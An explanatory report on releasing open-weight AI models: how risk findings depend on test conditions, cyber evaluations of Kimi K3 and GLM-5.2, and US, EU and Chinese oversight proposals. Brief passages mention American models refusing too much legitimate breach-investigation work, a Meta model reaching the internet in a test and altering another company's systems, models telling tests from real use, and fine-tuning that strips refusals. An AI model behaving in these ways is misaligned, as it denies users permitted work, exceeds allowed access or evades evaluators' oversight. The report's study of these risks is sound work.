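# Release Decisions for Open-Weight AI Models and the Reuse of Risk Findings

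## What is an open-weight release, and what is a risk finding?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies publish such models for others to build on. The strongest are months rather than years behind the leading closed models, whose weights are kept private. Publication also makes the models available to people who want to use them for cyberattacks or other serious harm, and nobody can recall the copies. Developers and governments therefore test models before or soon after release. Their conclusions about what the models can do and how much danger they add are called risk findings. Each finding concerns the particular weights tested and depends on the methods used to test them. After the release, other people retrain the model, connect it to new tools and build successors to it, so anyone who relies on the finding has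 to ask whether it still holds.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights, and converts the result back into text. A developer sets the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing a finished model takes far less computing power and skill, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in a 2024 report on open weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of new examples.

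Weights are stored as ordinary files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put their size at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters. An external hard drive can hold that much, but running the model takes many specialised chips.

Users of a hosted service never receive these files. They send requests over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. Next are chat applications and programming interfaces, then services that let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download. Open-weight release comes after these, followed by releases that also include the training data and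 code. At the far end, the developer releases everything with no restrictions on use.

Only that far end is open source in the full sense. Most models that people call open source are released without their training data or training code, and many have restrictive licences. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists limits on commercial use and on the volume of use, branding requirements, and bans on using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight". For a risk assessment, the licence matters less than the fact that people can download the weights, because licence terms will not stop someone who is planning a crime.

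### From the developer to the user

In a closed service, one company usually makes the model, stores it, runs it and decides who may use it. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights can divide these roles among several organisations. Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, is an example of this division.

Moonshot developed the underlying model, Kimi K2.5. It chose the training data, trained the model, including any built-in safeguards, wrote the licence and decided when to release it. Until then, it could still change or cancel anything.

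The next link is normally a download site such as Hugging Face, where Moonshot also posted K3. The site stores the files and displays the documentation. It can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it cannot control copies people have already made.

Cursor was the fine-tuner. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge, related skills and how efficiently each would run. It then trained the model further on a large body of mostly programming text. Next it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Cursor ran this stage inside its own harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The harness lets Composer 2 edit files,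 run commands and search the web. Composer 2 is therefore a derivative, a model made from another model's weights, and Cursor, not Moonshot, decided what it would learn and which tools it would have.

A host supplies the computers that run the model. Cursor, for example, reached K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). A host can log requests, filter them and close accounts, but only for its own customers. When the K3 weights came out, seven hosts were already offering the model through the OpenRouter marketplace, so a customer turned away by one could try six others.

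The user, at the end of the chain, sets the task and supplies the code but may not know which model is doing the work. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer found the model's identifier within hours by intercepting the traffic between Cursor's tool and its servers. One of Cursor's founders later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Until then, a customer who had read a risk finding about K2.5 had no way to tell that it was relevant to Composer 2.

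Information is commonly lost in this way when people build on open-weight models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face to see whether restrictions on use carried over from a model to its derivatives. Public evidence of the restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps of derivation. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of the descendants lacked enough evidence to determine which restrictions applied. The audit covered licence terms, not safety tests. But risk findings also reach a derivative's users only if somebody chooses to pass them on, so there is little reason to expect them to be passed on more reliably.

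### What release gives up, and what it gains

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Some releases do not depend on a site that could take them down. For example, the French company Mistral AI distributed Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing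 protocol with no central operator.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its means of responding to misuse. It cannot see what people do with their copies, ban an abusive user or force anyone to install a corrected version. Filters that check requests and answers run outside the model, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the released files, but fine-tuning can remove them, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Tse and colleagues observe that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the people who misuse a model don't need the skill to fine-tune it themselves.

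A model's large size limits to some extent who can use it at first, but it does not restore the developer's control. NTIA noted that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect than they do on a laptop. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

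The benefits come from the same loss of control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government testing body, lists several. Organisations can run a model privately without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and pay only for the computing. They can also depend on it, because no provider can alter or withdraw it. A hospital that builds a record-keeping system on downloaded weights can keep using the same model. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can adapt open models to minority languages and specialised tasks that would not justify training a model from scratch.

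Open weights also benefit safety research and defence. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that researchers discovered how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. It also cites the winners of a US government contest in automated cyber defence, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Tse and colleagues, who set out the benefits at length, say that these don't settle whether a given model should be released. That depends on what malicious users could do with the model, which is the subject of a risk finding.

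### The conditions of a risk finding

Suppose a testing body publishes this finding about an invented model called Heron: "Heron gives no significant help with a cyberattack." The sentence summarises an experiment rather than describing Heron alone, and a reader needs seven further facts to know what the experiment covered. The table lists them for this invented case, with the computing budget counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

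| Condition | In the Heron finding | A case the finding does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | The files published on 2 March 2026 | A compressed copy, or Heron 1.1 |
| Permitted modifications | None | A copy fine-tuned to stop refusing |
| Elicitation effort | Three testers refined their prompts for two weeks | A team that works on it for six months |
| Tools and computing budget | A command line without web access; five attempts per task, 2 million tokens each | Web access and 500 attempts |
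| User skill | Programmers with no security training | Professional intruders |
| Comparison baseline | The same people using the best open-weight model already available | The same people with no AI at all |
| Date | 20 March 2026 | A year later, with better harnesses and different rival models |

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to perform at its best. In real assessments, the findings can depend heavily on elicitation and on the other entries. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 100 million tokens for each run against a simulated network. It acknowledged that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to tune its set-up to them. Testers choose the token budget, and an attacker may choose a different one. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token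 run cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The conclusion of a risk test can reverse depending on the user's skill. A model that explains basic techniques may help a beginner a great deal and a professional hardly at all, so a finding of "no significant help" is meaningful only if the testers say which users they had in mind. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, all of whom gain access through an open release: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with a single computing node, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's.

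A risk finding's baseline needs a date because existing models keep improving. Testers often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A comparison with "the best open-weight model available" would therefore have used a different baseline in July than in June.

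Readers may even need to check that the released weights are the ones that were tested. The results for K3 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They first published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot posted the weights, so a reader who applies the results to a downloaded copy has to assume that the files match the model they tested.

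Evaluations designed for the specific dangers of open weights are still rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation criteria the paper proposed, and most met none.

### Why "can" and "cannot" findings differ

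The K3 study contains one finding of each kind. The institutes tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. From that success, the institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The nine failures are relevant to how reliable the model is, but they do not contradict this conclusion, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

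A finding that a model can do something shows that ability only under the conditions tested. K3 succeeded on a simulated network with no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms and a path deliberately included for the attacker. This does not establish how K3 would fare against a well-defended company.

The institutes also counted how often each model reached arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, meaning that an attacker could run any program on the target. K3 reached it in none of 41 cases, while the most capable models averaged 20. This is good evidence that K3 was much weaker than those models in this test, but poorer evidence that K3 cannot reach arbitrary code execution. If the 41 cases were a random sample of similar flaws, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all of them about one time in twenty.

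The same arithmetic applies to the simulated network. Suppose K3 has a 10% chance of completing the attack on each attempt. The probability of ten failures in a row is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If many teams ran this same test on K3, about one in three would see no success and might report that K3 could not complete the attack.

More attempts reduce this element of chance, but they don't correct a poor harness, which will keep failing for the same reason. AISI cautions that when a model stalls partway through an attack, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the second problem without any change to the weights. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not appear during testing.

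For these reasons Tse and colleagues treat ordinary tests, in which testers only send inputs and read outputs, as a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Testers can get closer to the true limit with a worst-case test, in which they first modify the model as a capable attacker might. Thinking Machines did this before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, tested them in areas including biology, chemistry and cyber, and had four outside organisations examine Inkling separately. It concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

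That conclusion is partly protected against weak testing because it compares models. If the testers underestimated Inkling and its rivals equally, all the scores are too low, but the ranking may still be right. The ranking could be wrong if a technique nobody tried would improve Inkling's results more than its rivals'.

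## Who reviews open-weight models before release today?

Thinking Machines designed its own tests for Inkling, chose its own outside examiners and published the weights without needing government approval. This is the usual arrangement as of December 2026. The United States has a voluntary testing programme for powerful models, but officials have reportedly excluded open-weight models. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models, open or closed, to assess the risks themselves, and it can fine those who don't. China mainly regulates AI services offered to its own public.

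Government testers examine some open-weight models. The UK and US institutes examined Kimi K3, but neither had the power to delay its release.

### The US executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

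The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to the model, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

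Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then the public at a later date that the order does not fix. This sequence suits a hosted model because the company can open accounts for each group in turn and close them if something goes wrong. A developer of an open-weight model could also follow it by holding back the weights until the partners had finished. Summaries of the order, such as the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, usually describe the government's access more loosely, as coming up to 30 days before release.

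The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the programme. The NSA makes the decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only has to be part of the consultation. The order does not mention CAISI, the NIST body that tested K3.

The order also does not allow officials to hold up a release. Under its terms, the section on frontier models cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit covers the development, publication, and distribution of models, so it protects a company posting weights as clearly as one opening a hosted service. The order does not mention open-weight models, so it contains no exclusion for them.

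### The unpublished framework

Press accounts are the source for the exclusion of open-weight models. On 4 August, White House officials briefed AI companies behind closed doors on the finished framework. They told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models under it, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

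The reports differ slightly on how far the exclusion goes. Bloomberg's report opens with the models of Chinese rivals but then treats the decision as covering open-weight models in general. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, which relies on the news site Axios, describes a framework limited to closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes that the exclusion appears to cover American open models too, including those of Meta and the start-up Reflection AI.

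Without the text, nobody outside the programme can tell how the harder cases should be classified. Suppose a company offers a model only as a hosted service but has announced that it will release the weights in a month. Officials could treat the model as closed and test it, or treat it as open and not test it. The choice would matter because that month is the last time a test could affect the decision to release the weights.

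The White House does not plan to release the framework, according to Tech Brew's account of the Axios report. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. A company that wants to rely on a risk finding therefore can't check what "state of the art" means or compare the government's test conditions with its own. If the reports are right, the absence of a government warning about an open-weight model is not evidence that it is safe, since officials may never have tested it under the programme.

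### The export-control directive on two closed models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without any review programme. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The fullest official account is a letter from five Democratic senators to the administration, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

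The department used its export powers and cited an undisclosed national security concern. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, meaning that a user had found a way past the model's safeguards. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

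Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to both models. An order like this would have to reach the developer of an open-weight model before release, partly because public download sites don't check users' nationality.

The episode also casts doubt on how voluntary the US programme is. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. The government's threat is much stronger against a company selling access to a closed model, because it can interrupt that access, than against one that has already released its model's weights.

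The senators asked what standards the administration applies, which agencies decide, how a company can present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. None of their nine questions was about whether or how the government would review open weights. They brought up open-weight models because they feared that sudden restrictions on American models would push customers toward Chinese ones.

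Their evidence for that fear is thin. They point out that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this shows what investors expected, not what customers did. They also describe a company that relied on a Chinese model while investigating a breach caused by OpenAI models, but it did so because American models refused too much of the work, not because of a government order.

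### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
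- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

Mascellino reports no separate treatment of open weights. A signatory that publishes a model's weights could fully carry out the four steps only before the release. An external auditor can conclude that a company follows its procedures well without deciding whether a particular set of weights is safe to publish.

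The accord applies only to its six signatories. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, have not signed it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, even for the signatories. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

As of early December, the external audits are still only planned. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, and CNA's report on the White House's statement lists two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls, including some to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have a board committee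 meet to review compliance.

### The bill blocked in the Senate

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make early government access mandatory. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner requested unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

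The bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

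In Roll Call's account, these duties apply to frontier developers in general, with no distinction between open and closed releases. If "release" includes posting weights, the 45 days would be most useful because they would come before anyone can make a copy. The bill's definitions would determine whether it does include them, and whether the board would have authority over a foreign developer with no American office.

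How well a bill covers open-weight models depends on its drafting, as two other bills show. Warner's separate Secure AI Act, proposed in July, covers models that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance as well as those that already do (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). That wording fits open-weight models well. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* expressly covers open-source release.

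A reviewer with access to a model may also have no say over its release. Under the July bill, according to King & Spalding, companies would have to let the government test covered models, but they would not need its approval to release them or have to fix what it found. The NSA's director would only share guidance to inform voluntary action. A draft by Senate negotiators would go further, according to a 14 September report by Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which cites Reuters. It would give the government power to block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

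Cruz argued that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States competes with China. He said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In an article published the same day, another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing before deployment. Disagreement over who should hold the power was therefore a large part of what stopped Warner's bill, and would remain even if every senator wanted tests.

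### European duties for open models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required these developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

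Developers of qualifying open models are exempt from the two documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary because, according to the law's preamble, a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing much about the data used to train it.

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said that some licence restrictions rule out the exemption, such as allowing only non-commercial use or requiring users to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify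 because of its terms for larger businesses.

The exemption also ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model does so when its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can designate other models on the basis of their capabilities. Article 55 then requires the developer, whether or not the weights are public, to:

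- evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Publishing weights makes a model easier to inspect, which is a reason to require less documentation but not less risk assessment, because the model can still do everything it could before. Under the Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. The preamble says that developers can estimate their computing needs before training starts, and that early notice is especially important for models they plan to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

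Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers with models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

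A developer does not need the Commission's permission to publish. The developer carries out the assessment, and the Commission can check it. After a late check, a developer can still correct a closed model effectively, but not weights that people have already downloaded. For open models, the threat of a fine therefore has to give the developer a reason to test properly before release. Separate rules cover when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on its own duties.

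### China's rules for services and guidance for developers

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services. Interim measures in force since August 2023 make companies responsible for AI services they offer to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. They therefore apply much more clearly to a Chinese company's own chatbot than to weights it posts for foreign developers to download.

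China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance, not a licensing system. It can influence how Chinese developers prepare a release, but it does not give American or European customers a government finding about the model they download.

### The dispute over the US exclusion

The American argument began over possible restrictions on Chinese models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly using distillation to copy abilities from American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Some officials considered restricting open-weight models, according to The Straits Times, and technology companies objected.

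On 24 July, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights increase competition. They also argued that open weights improve security, because defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, many outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, and reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

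The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They opposed a ban and "premature restrictions" but endorsed rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They did not say whether the government should test open models before release, so not all of them necessarily oppose government review.

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the letter. Of the six companies that later joined the September accord, only Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, The Straits Times reports. Such reviews would not be a blanket ban on open weights. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones, while the signatories include companies that host open models or sell the chips to run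 them.

The White House has given only part of its reasoning in public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the framework should be flexible. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That argument applies to compulsory rules for any kind of model, so it is not a reason for a voluntary programme to accept closed models and leave out open ones.

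In an interview quoted by Tech Brew, Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI. Tech Brew guessed that leaving open models out of the tests might be meant to encourage US companies to publish more of them, but noted that the White House had not commented on the exclusion. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that American developers are supposed to overtake.

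Tech Brew suggested a second possible reason: users can strip the safeguards from an open model, which would make a safety review rather ineffective. This is a good objection to a review that checks only whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it is much weaker against a worst-case test like the one Thinking Machines ran on Inkling, because that test examined a model closer to what a criminal would have after stripping the safeguards.

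MacCarthy answers the objection differently, arguing that people can also remove safety features from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave the features out. The comparison is only partly right, because someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights avoids two obstacles. A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect a customer's data and close the account, and distillation produces a new model that may lack some of the original's abilities.

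MacCarthy's example from Meta is more persuasive. A vendor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt it from the same testing. The danger here comes from a model misbehaving in ordinary use, without anyone removing safeguards, so the same fault could harm users of both hosted and downloaded models.

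MacCarthy also believes that a review needs consequences, and he would ban models that fail. Critics reply that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding companies from downloading them but not criminals abroad. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law.

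Such a ban could make a model as large as K3 considerably harder to use, but it would do less to restrict a small model that runs on a laptop and circulates through file sharing. It would not bind a well-equipped group using computers outside US jurisdiction, whatever the model's size. MacCarthy accepts this limit and proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers, using access to the American market as leverage. He thinks exempting open models would give up that leverage.

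The lobbying has continued. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to protect access to open weights, citing lower costs and benefits across many industries. Lawmakers could do this and still require tests before release, as long as models that passed remained available to download.

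## How could a regulator review a model and approve its release?

A law that requires tests before release also has to settle which models to test, whether the developer must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous, what decisions the regulator can make, and what anyone can do once the weights are public. Governments and researchers have proposed five main designs. The table gives a typical version of each, but lawmakers could draft the notice and licensing schemes in many ways.

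| Design | What triggers review | Who tests | Who has to prove the case | Possible decisions | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Signs of serious risk, often in a model already public | Government, using developers' and researchers' results as well as its own | The government, before it restricts anything | Keep watching, warn defenders, or seek restrictions | More testing; help for defenders |
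| Notice and waiting period | A planned release of a powerful model | The developer, then the government during the wait | The government, if it wants to stop the release | Let the period run out, ask for changes, or go to court | Incident reports; fines for failing to give notice |
| Licence | A planned release of a powerful model | The developer, with official or approved outside testers checking | The developer | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | Fines for breaking conditions; orders to hosts |
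| Tiered release | The model's assessed risk | Developers and government AI safety institutes | The developer, with stronger evidence for more open tiers | Public weights, downloads for vetted users, use without download, or no release | Stricter tiers for later models |
| Antitrust safe harbour | A company's claim to antitrust protection | Independent evaluators | The company | Publish on schedule, or hold the model until it passes | Possibly, loss of the protection |

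The burden of proof determines what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose testers cannot tell whether Heron, the invented model discussed earlier, would help an amateur attack a hospital's network. The developer can publish when the waiting period ends if the law requires only notice, but if it requires a licence, the weights stay private until somebody produces better evidence.

### Monitoring without restriction

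In 2024, the US agency NTIA compared three options in *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of its report on open weights: restricting the release of powerful models' weights, monitoring risks while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring. Officials would collect test results and other information from developers, download platforms and independent auditors, and would act against a model only if the evidence justified it.

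NTIA expected this approach to preserve the benefits of open models while giving the government time to hire staff and develop tests. It also expected high costs for the government, and disclosure duties that could burden small companies and expose trade secrets.

The main weakness of monitoring for open weights is its timing. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February. Its safeguards also allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. By the time CAISI finished, people had been downloading the weights for three weeks. The findings could help defenders prepare and help officials judge the next model, but they came too late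 to affect the release.

### Notice and a waiting period

US merger law offers a template for this design. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal have to persuade a court. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to announce a release, hand over the model and wait. Senator Warner's proposal for 45 days of government access would provide the notice and the waiting period, but not necessarily the power to block a release.

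CAISI finished its review 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released. A review of that length would fit easily into 45 days, but it would fit into 30 only if officials decided how to respond to the results within about a week. A regulator testing several models at once would need more staff or more time.

This design is easier for a developer to plan around than a licence, because the developer knows in advance when the wait will end. But the government has to assemble its case against the model before the deadline. Once the developer releases the weights, they can't be recalled, even if the government later wins the argument.

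### A licence before release

A licensing requirement makes it illegal to publish a model until a regulator approves its release. The argument for licensing is that a regulator can correct a wrongful refusal by approving the release the following year, but cannot undo a wrongful approval.

Testers can rarely prove that a model cannot do something, so a regulator that demanded such proof would refuse nearly every model. A workable licence needs a standard that developers can meet, such as showing that even a modified copy would add little to the risk from models people can already download.

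Some supporters of licensing think the US government already practises a bad version of it. The AI news site Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the June directive against Anthropic arbitrary. Officials had acted after the models were on sale, without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and under export laws written for other purposes. Transformer's criticism is an argument for a statute that sets the tests and thresholds in advance.

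NTIA's objections to restricting weights also apply to licensing, and they grow stronger as it covers more models. Researchers would lose models they could otherwise inspect, and investment and skilled staff might move to countries with looser rules. Licensing only the few strongest models would do less harm.

### Tiered release

A licensing decision can allow partial release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. They want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry.

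Özcan and colleagues suggest that a developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that supports a precise claim about safety with tests and reasoning. They expect full public release to remain appropriate for most models. A model above a safety threshold that was also valuable to science could go only to researchers with checked credentials, which is how the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they can experiment but cannot copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

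Vetted downloads are the weakest of these tiers because one careless or dishonest user can make a restricted release public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers can't work independently on their own copy.

A tiered system also needs agreement on thresholds. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that the national institutes have different priorities. If each country set its own thresholds, a developer could publish from the most permissive country.

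### An antitrust safe harbour

Leading US laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes offering this safe harbour as a reward to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

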